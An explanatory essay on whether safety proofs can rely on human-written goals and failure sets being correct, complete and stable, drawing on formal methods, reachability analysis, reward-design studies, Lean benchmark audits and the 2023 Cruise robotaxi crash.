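# Can safety engineering assume that human-specified goals and failure states are complete and stay valid?

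## What a safety proof assumes about goals and failures

Safety engineering tries to keep systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and household robots from harming the people and things around them. Much of its evidence comes from testing, inspection and experience. For some systems, engineers also offer a guarantee. They prove that the system will achieve its specified goals and avoid its specified failures, or they put a bound on the probability that it will, given a model of the world in which it works. Several researchers now want the same kind of guarantee for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). But any such guarantee is relative to a specification that people wrote, which may contain errors, leave something out, or no longer match what people want ten years later. Proofs usually assume that the specification has none of these problems.

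A specification is a written statement, in mathematics or ordinary language, of what a system must achieve and what it must avoid. The goal is the part that states what the system should achieve. In machine learning, the goal is often a reward function, which assigns a number to the system's actions or their results. A failure state is a condition of the system or its surroundings that the specification forbids outright, and the failure set, F, contains all of these states. "Hazard" is a looser term for a circumstance that could lead to harm. For a car, ice on the road is a hazard and a collision is a failure state. Engineers look for hazards first and then decide which conditions to forbid, so the specification leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

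Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* says that verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". Verification supplies evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation tests the product in its intended environment, with its real users where possible, to see whether it meets their expectations. A system can pass verification and fail validation, and the handbook warns that this sometimes leads to the project being cancelled.

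Proof is used mainly for verification. It relies on formal methods, which are mathematically precise languages for describing a system and its environment, and techniques for analysing those descriptions. Writing a requirement in such a language can expose confusion in it, so formal methods also help a little with validation. The hard part is translating the world into formulas. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) cites an earlier survey of robot verification, which concluded that formalisation remains the most critical and most difficult task. The 2019 paper also lists "invalid abstractions" among practitioners' complaints.

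*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. It traces all the failures behind such accidents to requirements validation, where engineers check whether the safety requirements cover every hazard, and sometimes to the earlier steps that feed it. If this is right, a better proof tool would not have prevented those accidents. However, the paper gives no tally of accidents to support this sweeping claim. The claim also doesn't show that verification is easy elsewhere, since the aircraft industry pays for slow, expensive checking that few other industries would accept.

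### How a sound proof can miss

A small piece of logic shows where the two checks come apart. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s, and with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter they condensed it in 2000 into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, as Zave recounts in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*. Its core fits on one line:

W, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements, the conditions that people want to hold in the world. W stands for the domain assumptions, which are what the engineers take to be true of that world. S describes what the machine does where it meets the world. This S is narrower than a specification as defined above, because R states what people want and forbid. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together. Zave insists that requirements concern only the environment. For example, a driver's requirement is to avoid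 hitting anything, not to have particular numbers inside the brake controller.

For that driver's car, R is that the car never touches stopped traffic ahead. W is that the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and that the radar detects the traffic in good time and reports the gap correctly. S is that the controller applies full braking as soon as the gap shrinks to one metre more than the stopping distance. R follows from W and S, and a proof checker would accept the derivation. If rain cuts the braking to 3 metres per second every second, the proof is still valid but the car crashes, because W is false. If W and S do hold, the car stops short of the traffic, but a lorry behind may still run into it, because R covers less than the driver needed. If W contains a contradiction, anything follows from it, including R, so engineers have to check that W and S can hold together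 before they rely on the proof.

### From a failure set to an unsafe set

Control engineers often compute a guarantee instead of deriving it by hand, usually with reachability analysis. They need this analysis because a system that is outside F now may be unable to avoid entering it later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but it could put the car where braking can no longer prevent one. Engineers therefore look for a larger set than F, containing all the states from which the system can no longer be sure of staying out of F. This set is called the backward reachable tube, or more plainly the "unsafe set".

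Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, put the difference neatly: in F failure has already happened, and in the tube it is inevitable. Formally, a state is safe if

there is a control policy such that, for every disturbance policy and every time t ≥ 0, the state at time t lies outside F,

and every other state is unsafe. A disturbance is anything the controller does not choose, such as wind or a slippery patch, within limits that the engineer sets. The order of the clauses matters, because one way of steering has to work against the worst disturbance allowed.

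Hamilton-Jacobi reachability turns this definition into a computation. It starts with a function l(x), the signed distance from a state x to F, which is positive outside F and zero or negative inside it. A second function, V(x), gives the smallest value l will ever reach when the system starts at x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The unsafe set consists of the states where V(x) ≤ 0, from which even the best control ends in failure. To find V, a computer solves a differential equation backwards in time from F, typically on a grid of states. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. At a hundred grid points per dimension, two dimensions need ten thousand points and six need a trillion.

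The car in front of the traffic jam needs no computer. Its state has two numbers, the gap x to the stopped traffic in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and F is the set of states with x ≤ 0. The best control is full braking at 5 m/s². From speed v the car takes v/5 seconds to stop and covers v²/(2 × 5) metres on the way, so

V(x, v) = x − v²/10.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Any shorter gap is therefore unsafe, even before any contact. A gap of exactly 40 metres is also unsafe, because the car would stop touching the bumper ahead, which F counts as failure. At 30 m/s, the stopping distance is 90 metres. If the engineer allows for brakes that deliver anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises to 50 metres. Once the unsafe set is known, a designer can add a safety filter that lets any planner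 drive until the car nears the edge of the set, and then brakes.

This guarantee is real but easy to overrate. F is defined only over x and v, so no choice of F could include a cyclist beside the car, a child behind a parked van or a lorry following too closely. The calculation gives 40 metres whether or not the child is there. It also leaves out any delay between the decision to brake and the braking, though that fault lies in W. A one-second delay adds 20 metres at this speed.

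Qadri and colleagues point out that the unsafe set depends on the system's dynamics, while F does not. New tyres, for example, change a car's stopping distance but not the definition of a collision. A computer can therefore work out the unsafe set for each car, but somebody has to supply F. For some tasks, F is hard to write as a function even when the rule is simple to state. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* that the standard methods assume F is "perfectly specified a priori"; their own robot instead extends F from spoken instructions. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) still computes the tube for "a given failure set".

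### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this style of reasoning to AI systems in general. Their world model, which corresponds to W, describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. Their safety specification, which corresponds to R, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, if no proof is available, a bound on the probability that the system fails to meet it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they suggest lowering confidence in the proof accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, confidence in a proof that covers n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower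 bound is about 37 percent.

The discount covers mistakes in the world model but not in the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a specification without a substantial gap between what its writers specified and what they intended. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. They also grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. The braking car would be at level 3, among hand-written specifications of limited and tractable properties. Their definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that are relevant to the safety specification. By that standard, an effect that the specification leaves out is irrelevant and the modellers have no duty to include it, so an omission from the specification can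 carry over into the world model unnoticed.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the architecture covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall argument that the system is safe, which they regard as the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps. They allow that the missing steps may be implicit, but they also attribute aircraft crashes to failures in one of these steps, so it should be explicit.

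### The assumption, stated exactly

Let F*(t) be the set of states that people would count as failure at time t, supposing that someone could ask them about every state. For failures, the assumption is that

F*(t) ⊆ F for every t in the system's life.

The written set of failure states, F, must contain the real set, F*(t), from the day the system starts work to the day it is retired. Then a system that stays outside F also stays outside F*(t), and the guarantee covers the failures people care about, as long as W is also true. F can be larger than F*(t) without invalidating the argument. The written goal, however, must match the intended one over the same period, at least in the sense that it ranks the outcomes the system can reach as people would rank them.

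The assumption can fail in three ways. One is a specification error, a failure of correctness, in which the engineers write down something other than what they meant. Suppose they mean F to be a collision, but define it as a reading of zero or less from a radar unit mounted two metres behind the front bumper. The car can then stop with its nose almost two metres inside a van without violating the guarantee, because the radar reading is still just above zero. Another is an omission, a failure of completeness, such as the missing cyclist. Omissions are usually harder to find because a reviewer has no written sentence to compare with what the engineers meant.

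The remaining way is specification drift, a failure of stability. F was right on the first day and its text has not changed, but the town has since turned the road into a shared street, where people regard a car passing close to a pedestrian at speed as a failure even if it touches no one. F*(t) now includes these close passes, which F omits. Worn tyres, by contrast, make W false but leave F as good as it was. A guarantee can expire either way, but the remedies differ, because replacing the tyres does not add the missing failures to F.

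A very large F makes the containment condition easier to meet, but it usually makes the system less useful. Bajcsy and Fisac remark that if avoiding failure were all that mattered, one could simply not turn the system on. A large F can also make the system less safe, when keeping out of one forbidden state forces it into another. Suppose engineers add "braking harder than 3 m/s²" to F to protect passengers' necks. From 20 m/s, the car now needs about 67 metres to stop without entering F. If it is 50 metres from the traffic, every option leads into F, and F as a plain set doesn't rank whiplash against collision. A controller that respects the braking limit hits the traffic at 10 m/s, whereas full braking would have stopped the car with 10 metres to spare. Safety equipment can cause a milder form of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system added to an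 aircraft's electronics bay, which obliges the engineers to consider what happens when the suppression system itself fails.

### Early warnings about goals

The worry that human-specified goals may be incomplete or stop being valid is older than most of these methods. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised it in a lecture at the end of 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also gave a graver example, in which machines learn to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may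 win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

Wiener concluded that people had better check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This has become a standard quotation, but it usually appears without its condition, which is that people cannot efficiently interfere with the machine once they have started it, because its action is too fast and irrevocable. An earlier passage, in which a car may already have run into a wall by the time its driver reacts, describes the backward reachable tube in ordinary words. On this reading, the purpose most needs to be correct when people cannot intervene in time, and the requirement weakens the more they can.

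Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broader criticism in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). He uses the term "standard model" for building machines that optimise a fixed, known objective supplied by people. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics all follow this model, minimising a given cost or maximising a given reward. The objective is correct by definition in a laboratory or a game of Go, but Russell sees very little chance of specifying it completely and correctly in the real world. He argues that a highly competent machine and imperfectly specified human preferences are enough to cause catastrophe, even if the machine develops no wishes of its own. He proposes instead that machines remain uncertain about what people want.

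Much of the argument depends on how competent the machine is and whether anyone can stop it, and Russell supports the strong conclusion more with reasoning and analogy than with evidence. Two years later, he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and fifteen others, proposing a programme that depends on a written specification. The two positions are compatible, because a safety specification need not be an objective to maximise. The paper requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no pressure to keep optimising afterwards. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory, by contrast, is instructed to achieve "maximum productivity", which gives it no point at which it is finished.

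## Mistakes in the written specification

In experiments, people, including experts, often misjudge what the sentences in a specification mean. Specification errors can therefore go unnoticed, although they should be easier to fix than omissions or specification drift because the faulty sentence is already written down. A proof tool doesn't help, because it accepts a sentence whether or not it is right.

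Suppose a company wants its server to answer every request. An engineer writes this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how a system changes over time:

G(request → F answer)

G means "always", F means "now or at some later time", and the arrow means "if … then". If the server's program loses one request in a thousand, the formula is right and the program has a coding fault, which verification should find. If nobody has written that the server must keep customers' data private, the specification has an omission. A third kind of mistake appears if the server blocks all requests. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula holds at every moment and the server passes verification without answering anybody. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The engineer did write a requirement about answering requests, but it permits behavior the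 engineer never intended.

One could also call this an omission, since adding a line that requires the server to let requests in would fix it. The boundary isn't sharp, but a workable test is that something is a mistake if the specification already has a sentence on the matter that its author would reword after seeing what it allows. Leaving out the G is more clearly a mistake. The formula request → F answer applies only to the first moment, so a server could ignore every later request and still pass.

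### How often the specification is to blame

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, looked for the causes of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The incidents included a fatal crushing, an amputation, an acid spillage and the listing of a drilling rig. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage of incidents with each primary cause. The numbers in the last column are derived from these percentages.

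| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44 percent that engineers often cite is a rough figure. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 29 to 61 percent. The analysis gives each incident only one primary cause, so when a careless test misses a wrong requirement, an analyst has to choose which of the two to count. "Inadequate specification" also covers poor hazard analysis, so some of the 15 are probably omissions. The data are also old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats an analysis from 1995. HSE maintains that the findings still apply, but it added no newer incidents. The table is decent evidence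 that inadequate specifications cause a large share of control-system failures, but it doesn't show how many of those specifications contained a wrong sentence.

A 1993 study by Lutz, which Colyer summarises in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, separates the causes more finely. Lutz examined the software errors with potentially serious or catastrophic effects that engineers had found while testing two spacecraft, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. Lutz traced each fault in the program to a human error, and that error to a flaw in the way people worked. The software had the required function but performed it incorrectly in 52 percent of the Voyager cases and 47 percent of the Galileo cases. Apart from faults at the interfaces between components, the main human error was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements.

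Unwritten requirements played a part in nearly half of these misunderstandings. In the rest, the requirement was presumably written down, but it was imprecise or the developers misread it. Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to come from the requirements, whereas other errors more often came from design. However, the study covers only errors that testing caught. If the testers shared a mistaken idea of what the spacecraft should do, their tests would have passed and the error would not be among the 209.

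### Reading and writing formal specifications

Precise notation should make a wrong requirement easier to spot, but only if people can tell what the notation means. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as something people can interpret. No paper had tested this claim on anyone except its own authors. Siu and colleagues then tested it with 62 adults, using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express numerical limits and deadlines.

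Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a small grid, along with a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan the specification allowed would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some permitted plan would lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, with specifications written as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

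Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants did not do significantly better with the English version than with the formulas, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

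The 45 percent figure shouldn't be applied to engineering practice, because the task was new to all the participants, they earned only 67 cents for each correct answer, and nobody was harmed if they accepted a bad specification. The bias towards answering "valid" is more worrying, because reviewers read a specification to find the cases where it fails.

Writing specifications appears to be harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after hearing a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic (LTL) with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They had 90 students invent and answer questions about LTL, then chose the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings. They gave versions of these to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. The two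 student groups were wrong 23 and 24 percent of the time when translating formulas into English, and both were wrong 47 percent of the time when translating English into formulas. The researchers' error rates were 15 and 28 percent.

The most common writing error was a missing "always", as in the server example. At least one participant made this error on every question in every round. Some participants wrote formulas that no system could satisfy, such as G(Red) U (not Red), where U means "until". The participant presumably wanted a red light to stay on until it goes off, but G(Red) requires the light to stay on forever, so it can never go off.

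These rates probably exaggerate the problem, since the questions were chosen because they were tricky and the students were told to check only their syntax. In ordinary work, an engineer could test the formula on examples. Still, researchers who knew the notation got more than a quarter of short, isolated sentences wrong, and an industrial specification may contain hundreds of longer sentences that interact.

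### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is usually a short formula, and its designers can watch what the trained system does. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines whether watching the system leads experts to a correct reward function. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

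Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field an hour to solve a toy task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, express the aim exactly, and every learning algorithm on offer could learn from them.

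Nearly all participants (97 percent) added extra rewards or penalties anyway, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward function whose best policy wasn't the intended one. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither, reasoning that the first state is the worst and the last is the best. This ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, and it gets 0.3 for each step it spends hungry beside the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty again, and it gets −1 for each step it spends hungry and thirsty. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and never eat. Most participants (83 percent) compared states in this way, and only 30 percent remarked on how rewards add up.

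Trial and error hid some of these mistakes. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So at least 11 people had written a reward function that worked in the easier layout but failed in the harder one.

Tuning also tied the reward function to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded an alternative that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test, the same four reward values led to a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A reward function tuned this way mixes what people want with what helps one algorithm learn, so it may need rewriting when the algorithm changes.

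The study covers one small task, and most of its experts were students. A longer project would give people more time to notice that an agent never eats. But this task had a correct answer consisting of just four numbers, and Booth and colleagues note that in many real tasks it is hard even to say how to measure success.

### How engineers find specification errors

Some errors can be found without knowing what the author meant. The simplest check is whether all the requirements can hold at once. If they can't, no system can meet them all, and at least one must be wrong. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) develops an automatic procedure for this check.

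A check for vacuous truth catches the server that blocks everything. The engineer deliberately changes, or mutates, the specification by replacing one part with something much more demanding, and then runs the verification again. Here the engineer replaces "F answer" with "false":

G(request → false)

This means that no request ever arrives. If the server also passes this version, the part about answering played no role in its original success, and the engineer should find out why. Repeating the step for each part of each requirement shows which parts the system had to satisfy.

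Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches the problem in the textbook. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems used to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. One of their checkers looks for assumptions that contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. For example, a problem in CombiBench assumed that a property failed for every smaller number, although Lean could trivially prove that it held. A prover could then "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

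Another checker searches for counterexamples by trying concrete values until one makes the statement false. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" looks true but fails for n = 0, where the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. A counterexample can also expose a mistake in the original English. A problem in the ProverBench collection gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u, so even a perfect translation would have been false.

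The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems and proved that 398 of them were real defects. That is roughly 4 proven defects per 100 problems, though the audit counts several versions of the same collection separately. More than half of the proven defects are in ProverBench, mostly because its files assumed statements as axioms, so a prover can cite what it is supposed to prove. The true number of errors may well be higher, since these tools find only defects that a computer can demonstrate from the formal text.

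To find a specification that is consistent but too weak, engineers need some information about what its users want, such as a few inputs with the correct outputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a method that changes the correct outputs and counts how many of the changed ones the specification rejects. In one example, a program should return the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had rated an AI-written specification for this program "strong", but it required only that everything in the output occur in both lists and that nothing occur twice, so it would accept an output that left out some of the common elements.

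For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. The specification rejects [2, 3, 4], because 4 is not in the first list, and [2, 2, 3], because 2 is repeated. But it accepts [2] and the empty list, so it catches only two of these four wrong outputs. Also requiring that an element be in the output if and only if it is in both lists catches all four. The method depends on the examples people supply, however. If no example has repeated elements in the input, the method can't show how the author wanted the program to treat them.

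Engineers can also have two people formalise the same requirement separately and use a tool to check whether the results are equivalent. If one writes the server requirement with G and the other without it, the tool can produce a sequence of events that one formula allows and the other forbids, such as a first request that arrives after five seconds and never gets an answer. Someone who can't read either formula can still say whether that sequence is acceptable. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing people several specifications to choose from, instead of asking whether a single one is valid.

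Some differences between two versions of a specification are harmless. The original ProofNet collection spelled out the definition of a "perfect set", while a later version uses the definition in Lean's library. A mathematician would treat the two as the same, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because people make the same mistakes. Greenman and colleagues found that "always" was often missing, so two engineers could easily leave it out independently, and comparing their specifications would show no difference.

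### When proofs become cheap

For decades, formal verification was limited to a few critical systems because proofs took so much work to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, since a language model can write nonsense without harm if a reliable checker rejects every invalid proof. In September 2026, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines that the AI model Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. This statement takes one line, and a reader can check it without reading the proof.

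A month later, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, turned to ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source software unusual inputs to make it crash.

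The specification for all this work was modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that, within a model of a particular processor and operating system, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This result is valuable because it rules out a class of bugs that attackers exploit. Proving it at this scale was possible partly because "does not crash" means much the same for every library, so nobody had to work out what each one is for. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy the property, much as the server that blocks all requests satisfies its formula.

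Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that, in general, as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes getting the specification and the model of the world right. They write for a company that sells verification services and so has an interest in this being hard, but others without that interest make similar points. Wayne (2026), who teaches the specification language TLA+ and advocates its use, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that engineers need a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ can't express some properties they might want.

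In mathematics, AI has already proved the wrong statement in some cases. Volunteers have translated many of Paul Erdős's hundreds of open problems into Lean. Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on its own, but the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In problem 480, the translation required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. These proofs were valid, and the kernel correctly accepted them. In mathematics, a suspiciously short proof reveals the mistake, which does little harm. When a controller meets a weak safety requirement, an easy proof doesn't reveal the mistake because it looks like the result of good engineering.

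### Whether AI can repair specifications

If AI can write the proofs, perhaps it can also correct the specifications, and it already helps. Lahiri cites an experiment on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. Language models wrote conditions from plain-English descriptions, and those conditions caught one bug in eight. Aristotle's trivial proof was also useful because it exposed a bad translation that people had missed.

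AI systems have been less reliable when asked directly whether a statement is right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 92 problems with known faults, each in English and in a Lean translation, and asked about six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of the errors it reported were real. Both models did best where a definition visibly differed from the English, and far less well where they had to work out whether the translation kept the mathematical meaning. The models were still useful as a first filter, provided that a person checked the errors they reported. Both are older than today's best models, so these results may be out of date.

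*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory, shows what can happen without that person. The AI system reviewed its own work several times without catching three false statements. When it couldn't prove them, it proposed increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the proof. It never concluded that the statements were false, which a human discovered by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking a statement when its proof keeps failing. A capable prover might learn to do this, since a computer can check a counterexample.

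Instructions can also be ambiguous, and better models won't remove that difficulty. Lahiri's example is the instruction to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings are consistent, and neither has a counterexample. A good model may guess correctly from the context, as a colleague would. But Lahiri argues that only the user can confirm the guess, and if it is wrong, a proof will guarantee the wrong behaviour.

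Sometimes a specification can be based on an existing artefact instead of a user's account of what they want. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating a body of formal mathematics from the proof language Rocq into Lean. People wrote one generator that produces the specification for every translation task, so their effort stayed constant as the number of tasks grew. This works because the original already determines what each translation has to mean, but most new systems have no such original. A mistake in the generator could also affect every task.

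When people have to decide, they can judge examples instead of formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they behave differently, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also can't detect a misreading of the request that all the candidates share, because it only asks about inputs on which they differ.

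## Whether a list of failure states can be complete

It is hard to tell when a list of failure states is complete, because an omission leaves no faulty sentence to find. Whether the list is complete also depends on what it is supposed to cover. A list has relative completeness if it covers every case that a chosen model or set of categories can express. It has absolute completeness if it covers every case that matters in the world, whether or not the model can express it. Software tools can check relative completeness but not absolute completeness.

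Suppose engineers decide what a driverless taxi should do after a collision by asking three yes-or-no questions: whether the car can still steer, whether it is blocking a lane, and whether a passenger is hurt. The answers have 2³ = 8 combinations, so the engineers make a table with a row for each and fill in what the car should do. A tool will find any row they skip, but if they never ask whether someone is lying under the car, the table will lack that column and the tool will still report that all eight rows are filled in. Adding that question would double the table to 16 rows. Thirty questions would need more than a billion rows, so even checking relative completeness can take a lot of computation, although tools can often check many rows together.

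A tool can't find the missing column because it works only from the engineers' description of the world. The braking car's state is limited in the same way. It records only the car's gap and speed, so a failure set defined by those numbers must include both an empty road and the same road with a child on it, or neither. The set misses the child if it includes neither, and forbids driving on an empty road if it includes both. When a model doesn't record a difference that people care about, a failure set can cover the bad case only by forbidding the harmless one too.

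Leaving a failure state off the list is dangerous because of the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named in the 1970s. It holds that whatever is not listed is false or does not happen. People read railway timetables this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed. That is reasonable because the railway decides which trains run. Nobody has that control over hazards, yet a risk calculation that adds up the probabilities of the listed accidents gives every unlisted accident a probability of zero.

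### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. She ended up in front of an empty driverless taxi in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to get out of the traffic lane and dragged her 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

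Pulling over was meant to be the safe response. The aim is what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. The car's software was designed to pull over after a side impact, and its collision detector had wrongly reported one. The car requested guidance from Cruise's remote staff but moved without waiting for an answer. Koopman suggests that it may have moved so soon because city officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews.

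The detector's error was one of several causes of the crash. But pulling over would be just as dangerous after a real side impact if someone were under the car. Cruise surely counted injuring a pedestrian as a failure, but its design missed one way that could happen, in which a stopped car has a person underneath and the usual safe response causes the injury. The investigators found no hardware or software failure.

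Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to use in describing the event. Few people would have predicted this exact sequence, but "the car has hit someone and cannot locate them" covers it. That description is detailed enough for Koopman's suggested remedy, which is for the vehicle to wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

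The same car had handled uncertainty better a moment earlier. It had lost reliable track of the pedestrian, but its software treated any unidentified object in its path as a possible person, so it braked, though too late to avoid hitting her. Once it had stopped, there was no similar rule to prevent it from moving again.

### Why no list may be enough

The argument against absolute completeness starts with the number of things that have to go right. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars, unbroken rowlocks that fit them, and a hull that doesn't leak, and anyone can think of another condition to add. Similarly, "pull over after a collision" is good advice unless someone is under the car, someone's arm is caught in the door, or the car is on a fire hose.

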